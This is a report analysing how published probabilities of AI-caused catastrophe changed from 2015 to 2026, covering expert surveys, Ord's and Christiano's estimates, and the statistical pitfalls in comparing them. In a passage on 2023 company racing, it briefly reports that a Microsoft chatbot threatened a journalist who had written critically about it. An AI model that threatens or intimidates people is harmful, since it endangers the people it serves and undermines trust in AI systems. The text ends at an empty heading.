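# How Published Estimates of AI Catastrophe Changed, 2015–2026

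## What the figures measure and how they can change

An estimate of AI catastrophe is a published probability that artificial intelligence will kill everyone or do comparable, lasting damage to humanity's future. People in the field often call it a p(doom), for "probability of doom", an informal term that usually does not specify what counts as doom or by when it would happen. Researchers, forecasters, company leaders and survey respondents have given many such estimates since 2015, and they vary widely. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites a study in which a group of sceptics gave 0.1% and a group of worried participants gave 25%. Some estimates have also changed over the years, and what a change means depends on the type of number, the outcome and period it covers, and who gave it.

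### A degree of belief

Published estimates of AI catastrophe are subjective probabilities. Each is a number for how strongly a person expects an event, given what that person knows. They cannot be measured frequencies, because nobody has a count of AI catastrophes. The online explainer *What is "p(doom)"?* points out that a p(doom) of 20% does not mean that doom has happened in 20% of some set of past cases. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a long report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, called its own figure of about 5% a "highly-unstable, subjective estimate". Carlsmith gave a figure anyway, arguing that people who try to influence the future are making bets on it whether or not they write down the odds.

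Weather forecasts involve judgement, as estimates of AI catastrophe do, but anyone can score them by checking whether it rained on about three in ten of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, recalls how the psychologist Philip Tetlock made experts' predictions checkable by tying each one to an objective measure and a deadline, and then waiting. This method is little use for human extinction, because nobody would be left to score the predictions if it happened, and another year of survival does little to distinguish an estimate of 1% from one of 30%, since both made survival likely. Readers therefore have to judge a changed figure by the reasons behind it.

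Lohn, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, adds that a single number doesn't show how much its author knows. Suppose a die has three visible faces, one with a star and two blank, and three faces that nobody has seen. Judging by the visible faces, the chance of a star is one in three, even though half the die is unknown. Similarly, a forecaster can arrive at 25% with complete evidence, a quarter of it for catastrophe and three quarters against. Another can arrive at the same figure with 0.1% for, 0.3% against and 99.6% unknown, since 0.1 is a quarter of 0.4. The second forecaster has so little evidence that one new argument or impressive product could change the estimate a lot.

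### What counts as a catastrophe

Five definitions recur in the published estimates. The last two columns apply them to a pair of invented outcomes.

| Term | What has to happen | AI systems seize permanent control but kill nobody | People use AI to design a virus that kills 15% of humanity in three years; society recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | All humans die, or in some studies fewer than 5,000 remain | No | No |
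| Existential catastrophe | Extinction, or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential | Yes, on most readings | No |
| Disempowerment | Humans survive but permanently lose control of their future | Yes | No |
| AI takeover | AI systems seize control from humans, whether or not people die | Yes | No |
| Global catastrophe | More than 10% of people alive at the start of a five-year period die by its end | No | Yes |

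The 5,000 and 10% thresholds come from a 2022 forecasting tournament. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. With about eight billion people alive, the 10% threshold means more than 800 million deaths.

Existential catastrophe is the hardest of the five to define. *The precipice* (Ord, 2020) divides such catastrophes into extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and inescapable dystopia. *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, by the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), examines rival definitions and gives the example of a totalitarian regime that uses advanced technology to control the whole world permanently, so that humanity survives in misery. Greaves also points out that nobody living soon after such a takeover could be certain it was permanent. Carlsmith treats disempowerment and existential catastrophe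 as separate steps in the argument, which leaves room for a world where humans lose control but the future is still worth having. The table therefore includes the qualifier "on most readings".

Survey questions often combine these outcomes. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked AI researchers about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but the heading above the answers mentions only extinction. Lohn's brief describes the worried group's 25% as a probability of existential catastrophe on one page and of extinction on another. Ordinary usage is also inconsistent. In a forum poll, *Quick polls on AGI doom*, about 80% of 21 respondents did not count disempowerment as doom.

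The difference can more than double a person's number. In April 2023 Paul Christiano, a researcher in alignment (the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend), published a set of separate figures, which Young (2023), in *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model*, reproduced:

- AI takeover: 22%.
- Most humans die within ten years of the building of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete: 20%.
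- Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within the same ten years: 46%.

The 46% is the sum of 22% for takeover, 9% for mass death from other causes (such as more destructive war), and 15% for other failures (such as a permanent dystopia). Anyone who quotes "Christiano's p(doom)" has to choose one of the three figures.

### Horizons and conditions

An estimate's horizon is the period it covers. In a Tetlock project that Harford describes, AI systems forecast a less than 0.5% chance that AI kills around a billion people by 2030, and a less than 5% chance by 2050. A commenter on the forum post *Stop talking about p(doom)* imagines someone who thinks current language models will never lead to AGI (AI that matches humans at nearly all work) but that real AGI, once it comes, will be hard to align. Such a person could sincerely give a low number for 2030 and a high one for 2100.

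Estimates can also change because the period they cover changes. The time left until 2100 shrinks every year, so a person whose views never change should slowly lower their estimate for "by 2100" as safe years pass. "Within the next ten years" covers a later period each time the question is asked, so someone who has always expected dangerous AI in the early 2030s would have said almost zero in 2015 and something much higher in 2026. Some questions set no deadline. Grace and colleagues asked one group their question without a deadline and another with the words "within the next 100 years", and the median answer was 5% both times. Either most respondents expected any disaster to come within a century, or they gave the deadline little weight.

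A conditional estimate gives the probability of catastrophe if something else happens. An unconditional one also has to allow for the chance that it does not happen. Leaving aside disasters that AI short of AGI might cause,

P(catastrophe by 2070) = P(AGI by 2070) × P(catastrophe by 2070, given AGI by 2070).

A researcher who thinks AGI is 50% likely by 2070, and catastrophe 20% likely if it arrives, has an unconditional estimate of 10%. If the researcher later decides that AGI is 90% likely by then, the unconditional estimate rises to 18%, even though AGI seems no more dangerous than before. And if one interviewer publishes the 20% and another publishes the 10% a year later, the researcher will appear to have become less worried. Carlsmith's 5% came from multiplying the probabilities of six premises, each conditional on the ones before it.

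Some estimates also depend on assumptions about what people do about the danger. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) told respondents to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". Christiano's 22% includes 15% for takeover by systems that humans themselves build. In a discussion of the figures, Christiano said that the 15% would rise to about 50% if nobody made any effort to prevent such a takeover, but doubted that "no effort" describes a coherent world.

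### Medians and means

A survey summarizes many answers in one number, and the choice of summary can matter as much as the answers. If five people answered 1%, 2%, 5%, 12% and 60%, the median (the middle answer when ranked) would be 5%, while the mean (the sum divided by five) would be 16%. The 60% answer accounts for the whole gap, since the other four average 5%. Estimates of catastrophe tend to be skewed like this because no answer can be below zero, so when the typical answer is 5%, others can be much higher but only slightly lower.

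The mean and median also respond to changes in different people's answers. If the person at 60% goes up to 90%, the mean rises from 16% to 22% and the median stays at 5%. If the person at 5% goes up to 10% instead, the median doubles and the mean rises only to 17%. Real surveys show similar differences between the two figures. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, 1,321 researchers gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% on the question with no deadline. On another question, about the long-run effects of machines that outperform human workers at every task, the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, while the median did not change. A journalist could therefore have reported either that researchers' fears had dropped by about a third or that they had not changed, depending on which figure the journalist used.

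### Four ways a figure can rise

A later figure can be higher than an earlier one because the same person changed their mind, the question or its time horizon changed, or different people answered.

An estimate is revised only when the same person or panel changes their answer to the same question. Carlsmith, for example, gave an estimate of about 5% in April 2021 and had raised it to more than 10% by May 2022, for the same scenario and the same 2070 deadline. A scientist's first public estimate of 20%, however alarming, is not a revision, because the scientist may have believed it for years. Small revisions are also somewhat suspect, because Christiano has admitted to saying 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, usually with no new evidence.

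The wording of a question can change estimates a lot. Grace and colleagues asked one random group about extinction or severe disempowerment from "future AI advances" and another about the same outcomes from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". Loss of control is one possible result of AI advances, so the answer to the narrower question should be no higher. The median was 5% for the broad question and 10% for the narrow one. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates gave answers nearly six orders of magnitude apart, depending on how the researchers asked. Estimates fell sharply when people first saw example odds for other unlikely events.

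When two estimates both state the date they run to, readers can easily see whether the time horizon has changed, but converting one estimate to the other's horizon requires assumptions about how the risk is spread over the years.

A composition effect is a change in the result that occurs because different people answered. If a newcomer at 30% replaces the person at 1% in the invented group of five, the median rises from 5% to 12% and the mean from 16% to about 22%, although no one has revised their estimate. Kestin and Soares provide a real comparison that could be mistaken for a change in opinion. Before a talk at Harvard in March 2026, their audience gave a median of about 50%, ten times the researchers' median in 2023. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book co-written by Soares, the speaker. They also selected ranges, whereas the researchers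 typed in numbers, and their question included the clause about unimpeded companies. Kestin and Soares list these differences themselves, along with more than two years of AI progress. Because all of these could have affected the result, the comparison doesn't show how much of the tenfold gap is due to that progress.

### Panels and repeated surveys

In a panel, the same people answer the same questions more than once. The Harvard study is a very short panel, in which 89 people answered both before and after the event. Of these, 29 moved up, 6 moved down and 54 did not change. Their mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Their median moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which looks like a much larger change only because the answers came in wide bands. These are real revisions, though some attendees may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. Panels also lose members. Of the 129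 people who filled in the first form, 40 did not complete the second.

A much longer panel, the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), has been running since 2025. *Introducing LEAP* describes it as a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts) and the general public. In June 2026, the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* returned for the first time to a question from the panel's first wave, about AI's impact on society by 2040.

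A repeated survey asks the same questions of a new sample each time. The 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the third in a series after 2016 and 2022, went to researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. Such a series can track a profession's overall opinion, but it cannot separate researchers who changed their minds from newcomers who arrived with different views. AI research is growing fast, so it has many newcomers. The 2023 survey also drew on six publication venues instead of two, though the team found that this had no notable effect. Of the people contacted, 15% took part, and it is harder to know whether the kind of researcher who replies has stayed the same since 2016.

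### The AI systems and their dates

An estimate can only have been prompted by events that came before it. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament made their last updates on 31 October, a month before ChatGPT came out, whereas researchers in the 2023 survey answered a year after ChatGPT's release and half a year after GPT-4's.

- March 2016: AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beats Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one.
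- May 2020: OpenAI describes GPT-3, a language model that can pick up many tasks from a few examples in its prompt.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT, a free chatbot, and language models reach the general public.
- March 2023: OpenAI releases GPT-4, a markedly more capable model.
- September 2024: OpenAI previews o1, the first widely available reasoning model, which works through a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek follows in January 2025 with R1, which anyone can download.
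- Early 2025: OpenAI's Operator, which uses a web browser by itself, and Anthropic's Claude Code, which writes and runs software, bring autonomous agents to paying customers. In July, AI systems reach gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, more than a decade ahead of the forecasts that Kestin and Soares cite.
- 2026: Agents take on longer work with less supervision. By October Harford can refer in passing to a hack of the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which the attack ran on a language model.

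## From the 2015 Puerto Rico conference to The Precipice

### A conference without a number

In January 2015, fourteen months before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, several dozen AI researchers and company founders met economists, lawyers and philosophers in San Juan, Puerto Rico. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) gives the programme and the guest list. The institute, a think tank founded in 2014, wanted the guests to identify research that would increase the benefits of AI and avoid its pitfalls. Three founders of DeepMind sat on the organising committee. One session, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", covered the idea that AI might improve itself until it far exceeded human ability. The organisers asked its speakers, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Elon Musk, which outcomes were likely and how to make a good one more likely.

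The 2015 Puerto Rico conference produced no public risk estimate. The organisers kept journalists away and barred guests from sharing anyone's talk without permission, so any probability a speaker may have given was not made public. The public results were an open letter and a set of research priorities. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2015), written from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, describes both. The news agency Pressenza also reported that most AI researchers at the conference guessed that human-level AI would arrive before 2060. This forecast doesn't imply a level of risk, since someone can expect human-level AI by 2060 and also expect it to go well.

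Christiano, Ord and Soares all attended the 2015 conference, as did Katja Grace, who went on to lead the repeated surveys of AI researchers. Attendees had presumably already thought about the danger, years before some of them published an estimate.

### The figures of 2015

The most elaborate estimate available at the time came from a survey of four groups of experts, conducted in 2012 and 2013. Müller and Bostrom published the full results in 2016 in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. They asked respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human, would exist at some point. Respondents then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

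| Group | Replies | Response rate | Mean probability of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 49% | 18% |
| Attendees of two AGI conferences in Oxford, 2012 | 72 of 111 | 65% | 24% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 10% | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 | 29% | 8% |
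| All | 170 of 549 | 31% | 18% |

The overall 18% depends heavily on who replied. The AGI conferences supplied 42% of the answers, and without them the mean would be about 12%. The Greek researchers and the most-cited authors together averaged about 7%. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences that the more worried groups attended, and they link the higher response rates there to people knowing who was asking. Some sceptics refused on principle. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, replied that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire".

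Most of the people surveyed did not reply, so Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 of them and got three more answers. They used these to check for bias in the predicted dates of machine intelligence, but reported no such check for the catastrophe question, where bias would matter most for this report. They also published only means for that question, although they gave medians for the others. Answers to such questions are usually skewed, so the typical respondent's estimate may have been well below the mean of 18%.

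A 2015 blog post by the security company Sophos, *1 in 5 experts believe artificial intelligence will pose an existential threat*, misreported the result by treating the mean probability as a share of people. The mean would have been 18% whether all 170 respondents had answered 18%, with none thinking catastrophe likely, or 31 had been certain of it and the other 139 had ruled it out. The post also gave the number of experts surveyed as 550, which is the number invited.

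A month after the Puerto Rico conference, the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organisation, published *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation*, in which Pamlin and Armstrong (2015) put the chance of an "infinite impact" from AI at 0–10% over 100 years. They defined an infinite impact as the end of all human life or a collapse of civilisation into great suffering with no recovery. This is close to existential catastrophe, but it leaves out a permanent dystopia in which civilisation keeps running.

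AI was the only threat for which they gave a range, 0–10%. The top of that range was 2,000 times their 0.005% estimate for nuclear war. They also estimated the chance of reaching a threshold from which an infinite impact could follow, and for AI this was again 0–10%. They reasoned that an extremely intelligent AI whose goals left out human survival would be more likely to cause extinction than a lesser disaster. They called all the figures placeholders, assembled from existing estimates to encourage better ones. The AI range is hard to contradict because someone could move from 0.1% to 9% and still be within it.

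Stuart Armstrong, who wrote the report's chapter on the individual threats, had sounded much more worried the year before. Aird (2020), a public spreadsheet of such estimates, lists a 2014 interview in which Armstrong put the chance of humanity not surviving AI at 33%, 40% or 50%, depending on the moment and the kind of AI, and said the number "fluctuates a lot". The 50% was for AI that is "actually superintelligent". If that figure assumes such AI is built, it is consistent with at most 10% over a century only if superintelligence has at most a 20% chance of arriving in that time. Neither source contains evidence that Armstrong had become less worried in between.

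The highest estimates were second-hand. In January 2015 the popular blog *Wait But Why* placed people worried about AI on "Anxious Avenue", short of panic or hopelessness. Muehlhauser (2015), then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on alignment, thought this too mild. In May he wrote in *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence* that many of these people were roughly 65–85% confident that machine superintelligence would lead to human extinction. Others were more hopeful. One researcher put the chance of really good outcomes at 65% and of extinction at about 35%.

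Muehlhauser's account is useful evidence that very high estimates existed well before ChatGPT, but it is much less useful as a baseline because he didn't name the people who held them, say how many there were, or give a date by which they expected a catastrophe. A reader in 2026 can't find out whether those people have changed their minds.

### After AlphaGo

AlphaGo's victory in March 2016 might have led people to revise their estimates. A copy of Aird's spreadsheet from 20 May 2020 has nine AI entries in its main list of estimates, and none is a new figure given after the match by someone who had given one before it. This is weak evidence that views stayed the same, because these people seldom gave numbers at all and could have changed their private estimates without publishing them.

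Muehlhauser comes closest to a before-and-after case. In the 2015 post, ten months before the match, he noted in passing that computers did not yet reliably beat humans at Go, "but they will soon", so AlphaGo gave him little reason to revise his views. In October 2017 he added a footnote to the post saying that experts disagreed about how hard alignment would be. He wrote that his own models were "pretty pessimistic" but that he gave substantial weight to people who were often more optimistic. The footnote gives no probability and does not mention AlphaGo.

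Müller and Bostrom had suggested repeating their exact questionnaire later, which would have made the results easier to compare. The 2016 survey behind *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) instead went to different people and used a stricter definition of machine intelligence, so its 5% for an extremely bad outcome cannot be treated as a fall from Müller and Bostrom's 18%.

### Ord's one in ten

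*The Precipice*, published in March 2020, gave the field an easily remembered figure. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI in the next 100 years at about 1 in 10. The book's estimate for all existential risks was 1 in 6, so AI accounted for more than half. Engineered pandemics came next at 1 in 30, while nuclear war and climate change were each put at 1 in 1,000.

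The 1 in 10 is unconditional, and it rests on a view about timelines. Ord took the expert community to be giving roughly one chance in two to AI that outperforms humans at almost every task within the century. If unaligned AI is dangerous only once it reaches that level, the rest follows by division:

10% = 50% (AGI this century) × 20% (catastrophe, given AGI).

So Ord's implied conditional risk is about 20%, and his overall 10% would rise if AGI were expected sooner. The 20% is comparable to Müller and Bostrom's 18%, because their respondents assumed that high-level machine intelligence would exist. Ord's 10% does not assume AGI, so comparing it with the 18% would wrongly suggest that concern had nearly halved. The similarity between 18% and 20% should not be given much weight, since the first is an average over a lopsided sample with no deadline and the second is one person's judgement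 about a century.

Ord also wrote in the book that his estimates "incorporate the possibility that we get our act together" and start taking the risks very seriously, so they are lower than they would be for a world that carried on as before. Because the 10% already allows for some action on AI risk, later government action should lower it only if the response is better than Ord expected.

Ord cautioned that each of his estimates "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower", which for AI means anything from about 3% to 30%. Aird's *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (2020) objected that even this was surprisingly confident for such a subject, and that uncertainty about the order of magnitude might still be appropriate after years of research. A commenter on the post pointed out that rounding to the nearest power of ten produces an error of up to about a factor of three.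 On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint between 1% and 10% is 3.2%, and the midpoint between 10% and 100% is 32%, so anyone who rounds this way will report every belief between 3.2% and 32% as 1 in 10.

Aird also could not tell which disasters Ord's 1 in 10 covered. Ord mainly discusses AI systems that seize control of the future, but also mentions a slow handover of power to AI and deliberate misuse. An AI system might also make a catastrophic mistake while trying to do what its operators want, or destabilise the balance between nuclear powers without pursuing any goal of its own. If the 1 in 10 covers all of these, it is Ord's estimate for AI as a whole, but if it covers only takeover, Ord's total for AI must be higher by an unknown amount.

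### Shah's move from 5% to 9%

Around the time of Ord's book, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah revised an estimate in a comment thread. He had put the chance of existential catastrophe from misaligned AI, which he called "adversarial optimization against humans", at about 1 in 20, or about 1 in 10 without any effort by longtermists, people who give priority to humanity's long-run future. In reply to a series of questions, he then added that he had recently been thinking about discontinuous takeoff and was "pretty pessimistic" about it.

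In a discontinuous takeoff, AI abilities jump far ahead within a short time. A gradual takeoff would let developers find and fix problems in a series of weaker systems first, and much of the case for optimism depends on that chance. Shah thought the jump scenarios should add perhaps 5 percentage points to the estimate without longtermist effort and 4 to the overall estimate, bringing them to roughly 15% and 9%. The questioner joked that people might have to stop citing Shah as an optimist. Shah replied that he would not be surprised if the median at MIRI were around 50%, and that it was people with views like those who called him optimistic.

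This was a real change in Shah's estimate, made because he had thought more carefully about one scenario. No new AI system prompted it. Aird had already recorded the change by 20 May 2020, eight days before OpenAI published its description of GPT-3. Shah called the 1 in 20 "very made up" and said that all of the figures were anchored on an initial 1 in 10. According to Aird, the 5% was what Shah believed before taking other people's views into account, so it may never have been his considered estimate.

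### How few estimates there were

Aird, who worked with the research group Convergence Analysis, published the spreadsheet in April 2020 because nothing much like it existed. In *Database of existential risk estimates* (2020), he guessed that most of his readers had at some point seen the estimates of extinction risk by 2100 from an informal survey at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford. The survey had 13 participants, according to an academic review. Aird believed that its figures had helped shape his own choice of career and perhaps major decisions by many readers. He expected Ord's numbers to take over that role for the next dozen years.

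The May copy of the spreadsheet adds two estimates from 2020 that are very far apart. Buck Shlegeris, an alignment researcher, gave 50%. James Fodor, replying directly to Ord, gave 0.05% for one route to catastrophe and asked readers not to take the number very seriously. These are the nine AI entries in the main list:

| Who | Year | What the number covers | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 conference survey | 2008 | Extinction by 2100 from superintelligent AI | 5% (median) |
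| Armstrong | 2014 | Humanity does not survive AI | 33–50% |
| Pamlin and Armstrong | 2015 | Extinction or permanent collapse within 100 years | 0–10% |
| Survey of AI researchers | 2016 | "Extremely bad" long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence | 5% |
| Christiano | 2019 | Share of the future's expected value lost through failure to align AI | About 10% |
| Ord | 2020 | Existential catastrophe by 2120 from unaligned AI | About 10% |
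| Shah | 2020 | Existential catastrophe from AI working against humans | About 5%, then 9% |
| Shlegeris | 2020 | Existential catastrophe from AI | 50% |
| Fodor | 2020 | Existential catastrophe within 100 years, by one route | 0.05% |

The list has only two entries between the Puerto Rico conference and the end of 2018, and one of them is the placeholder range. Four of the nine entries date from 2020, and those four estimates differ by a factor of a thousand, so a trend line through the list would be meaningless. Hardly any two entries measure the same thing, either. Christiano's 10% is an expected loss rather than a probability, so it could reflect a 10% chance of losing everything or a 20% chance of losing half.

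Aird warns that many of the estimators had probably seen each other's numbers and talked to each other at length. The 2008 survey, Armstrong's interview, the 0–10% range and Ord's book all came wholly or partly from the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, which Bostrom directed. Ord had also helped word Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire. Agreement around 5% or 10% might therefore reflect a good shared argument, or people might have started from a colleague's figure and adjusted it a little.

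Beard, Rowe and Fox (2024) reviewed the methods for quantifying existential risk. They recommend structured ways of questioning experts, such as the Delphi technique, in which a panel answers in several rounds and sees the group's replies between rounds. They found that people in the field still often relied on weaker estimates when better ones existed.

### Ord's review in 2024

On 4 February 2024, Ord returned to the estimates in a talk in the San Francisco Bay Area. By then OpenAI had released GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4. In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord picked out three developments in AI since the book: the switch to language models, a race between large companies, and the involvement of governments.

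When Ord was writing the book, the leading systems were game-players like AlphaGo, which learned by trial and error to beat an opponent and had no information about human values. The book's main threat scenario assumed agents of that sort. Language models were not inherently agents, so the scenario no longer applied directly, although Ord expected people to build agents out of them. The models had also been trained on something like a trillion words of human writing, much of it about how people treat each other and what others think of it. Ord concluded that the difficulty was now "making them care" rather than getting information about ethics into an AI system. And because these models learned from human text, their abilities might rise quickly to the human level and then plateau or improve more slowly.

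But language models need enormous amounts of computing power. Ord argued that this had made once cautious, rather academic laboratories dependent on corporate partners who wanted products quickly. In early 2023 Microsoft used its investment in OpenAI to challenge Google's search business and released a chatbot that threatened a journalist who had written a negative story about it. Google merged its two AI laboratories and hurried its own models into products. Ord was "really worried" that such companies would push the laboratories into riskier releases and resist useful regulation.

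Ord also listed government actions: the American export controls on advanced chips in October 2022, President Biden's executive order on AI a year later, and the declaration that 28 countries and the European Union signed at a British summit. In 16 months, existential risk from AI had gone from an academic concern to a subject of world politics.

Ord called the effect of language models mixed, the racing bad and the governance good, and saw "no clear direction for the overall risk" from AI. He gave no new number, explaining that the original figures were rounded, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and that none had moved that far. He did say that climate risk had fallen and nuclear risk had risen, so his verdict on AI looks like a real judgement that the changes roughly offset each other, and not just reluctance to commit. His probability for AI may still have changed, because a move from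 10% to 7% or 15% would not have altered the rounded figure.

Some of Ord's reasons are now dated. He took comfort that AI systems were not agents and might plateau near the human level, but he was speaking in early 2024, seven months before OpenAI previewed o1 and about a year before autonomous agents reached paying customers.

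## The repeated survey of machine learning researchers since 2016

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI is the longest-running series of risk estimates from AI researchers as a group. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, led it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The median probability of an extremely bad long-run outcome was 5% in each of the three waves with published results (2016, 2022 and 2023), although several other answers changed.

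### Three published waves

For the first two waves, Grace's team contacted recent authors at NeurIPS and ICML, two of the top machine learning conferences, regardless of their views on risk. From June to early August 2022, the team surveyed a random half of the previous year's authors, because another survey was using the other half. Of those contacted, 738 responded, or 17%. In October 2023, the team added three more conferences and a journal, wrote to every author whose address it could find, and offered $50 for taking part. It reached 18,459 working addresses and got 2,778 respondents, or 15%, somewhat below the 2016 response rate.

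One risk question runs through all the waves. It has the same form as Müller and Bostrom's, with 100% to divide among five long-run outcomes, the worst being "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". But the "high-level machine intelligence" that respondents have to assume is stricter: machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help. The answer is therefore a conditional estimate with no deadline. Grace and colleagues set the waves side by side:

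| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median probability of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Median probability of an extremely good outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Year with a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Share who want society to give AI safety research more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |

Between 2016 and 2022, researchers became less hopeful about the best outcome but not more afraid of the worst one. Support for safety research rose by 19 percentage points over the same period and then hardly changed. The 2022 survey closed almost four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so most of the shift toward caution came before the release.

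In 2019, a different team asked authors from the 2018 NeurIPS and ICML conferences about the same five outcomes, and 524 of the 2,652 people contacted took part. Their median estimate for "extremely bad" was 2%. Either researchers' estimates fell and then recovered, or differences in the sample and the questionnaire are enough to move the median from 5% to 2%. The published figures are not enough to tell which. The median stayed at 5% only within Grace's own series.

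Results from the fourth wave, conducted in 2024, do not seem to have been published yet, though Grace wrote in October 2025 that they were "coming soon". The newest published answers therefore date from October 2023, almost a year before OpenAI previewed o1, and cannot show how researchers reacted to reasoning models or autonomous agents.

### What happened to the mean

The mean probability that respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, and chance is very unlikely to explain the drop. Even if individual answers had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the standard error of the mean would be about 1 point for the 559 answers from 2022 and about half a point for the 2,704 answers from 2023. The share of respondents who gave that outcome a probability of at least 10% also fell, from 48% to 38%.

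The median did not reflect this because people tend to answer in round numbers. If hardly anyone answers between 5% and 10%, the median will be 5% whenever more than half of respondents say at least 5% and fewer than half say at least 10%. In 2022, the median would have doubled if another two or three respondents in every hundred had answered 10%. By 2023, that would have taken another 12 in every hundred. Other medians in the survey were just as stable. In all three waves, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and an 80% chance that it would within thirty.

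Answers shifted from both extremes towards milder outcomes. The average probability of an extremely good outcome also fell slightly, so the lower mean does not indicate optimism.

Part of the fall may also come from changes in who answered. In 2022, 27% of respondents did not finish the survey, against 5% in 2023. If those who dropped out in 2022 were less worried than those who finished, the 14% figure was too high. The move from two venues to six is another possible cause. Grace and colleagues reply that NeurIPS and ICML authors made up 58% of the 2023 sample and had very similar opinions to the whole. But their detailed comparison covers only predicted dates for AI milestones, not the risk questions, so it is strong evidence that the new venues did not shift timelines but much weaker evidence about the mean risk.

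### Four versions of the question

In 2023 the team asked everyone the question about long-run effects, then one of three more direct questions about extinction, chosen at random. About half of respondents got the first of these and about a quarter got each of the other two. Because the assignment was random, the groups should have held similar views on average, and any large difference between their answers comes from the wording. The medians and means below are from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), and the last column is from Grace and colleagues.

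| What respondents gave a probability for | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" long-run effect, assuming high-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| "Future AI advances" causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same outcome, caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
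| The same outcome from future AI advances, "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The median was illogically twice as high for the loss-of-control wording, but the answers to the two wordings differed less than that suggests. The share of people answering at least 10% was 51% for loss of control and 47% for the other wording. Because these shares fall on either side of half, the median moved from one round number to the next. The means differ by a fifth.

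The gap between the first two rows is more puzzling. The first question is conditional on machines outperforming people at everything, which should make catastrophe more likely, yet its mean is only 9%, compared with 16.2% for the second question, which the same population answered. One plausible reason is that respondents to the first question had to divide 100% among five outcomes, including "on balance bad", while the second question called for a single probability of one disaster. The second question also explicitly includes disempowerment, which some people may not have considered "extremely bad".

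A journalist who compared the 14% from 2022 with the 16.2% from 2023 would report that researchers had grown more worried after ChatGPT came out, although the mean had fallen on the one question that both figures seem to come from.

Random assignment has also led to a misunderstanding about how many people answered the questions on extinction. Only 655 people answered the version with a 100-year deadline, so a reader who looks at that row alone could conclude that three quarters of respondents skipped the subject. Grace answered this and other complaints in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025. Of everyone who answered any question in 2023, 97% answered one of the two kinds of question that mention extinction and 95% answered the other.

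### Earlier dates with the same median

Between 2016 and 2022, the predicted arrival date of high-level machine intelligence moved one year earlier. Over the next fourteen months, it moved another thirteen years earlier. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, described the first change as a shortening of about eight years, because the predicted wait, counted from the date of each survey, had dropped from 45 years to 37. By 2023 the wait was 24 years.

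The later shift is well supported. It was statistically significant among respondents who named a year for a given probability, and authors from the old and new venues differed by only about three months in their predicted dates. But the dates depend heavily on how the question was asked. The 50% point was 17 years away for the half of respondents who gave years for fixed probabilities, and 34 years away for the half who gave probabilities for fixed years. When the team asked about the automation of every occupation instead of every task, which sounds like nearly the same event, the 50% date was 2116. That was 48 years earlier than in the 2022 survey, but the 2022 date had been later than the 2016 one.

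Comparing the 2047 date with the flat 5% median risk slightly exaggerates the contrast, because the two figures summarise answers differently. The survey team calculates the date by fitting a curve to each person's predictions and averaging the curves, so every answer affects it. The median risk changes only when answers move from one side of the median to the other. The mean risk is a fairer comparison, and it fell while the predicted dates moved earlier, which counts against the idea that shorter timelines by themselves raise estimates of catastrophe.

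### Who answered and who did not

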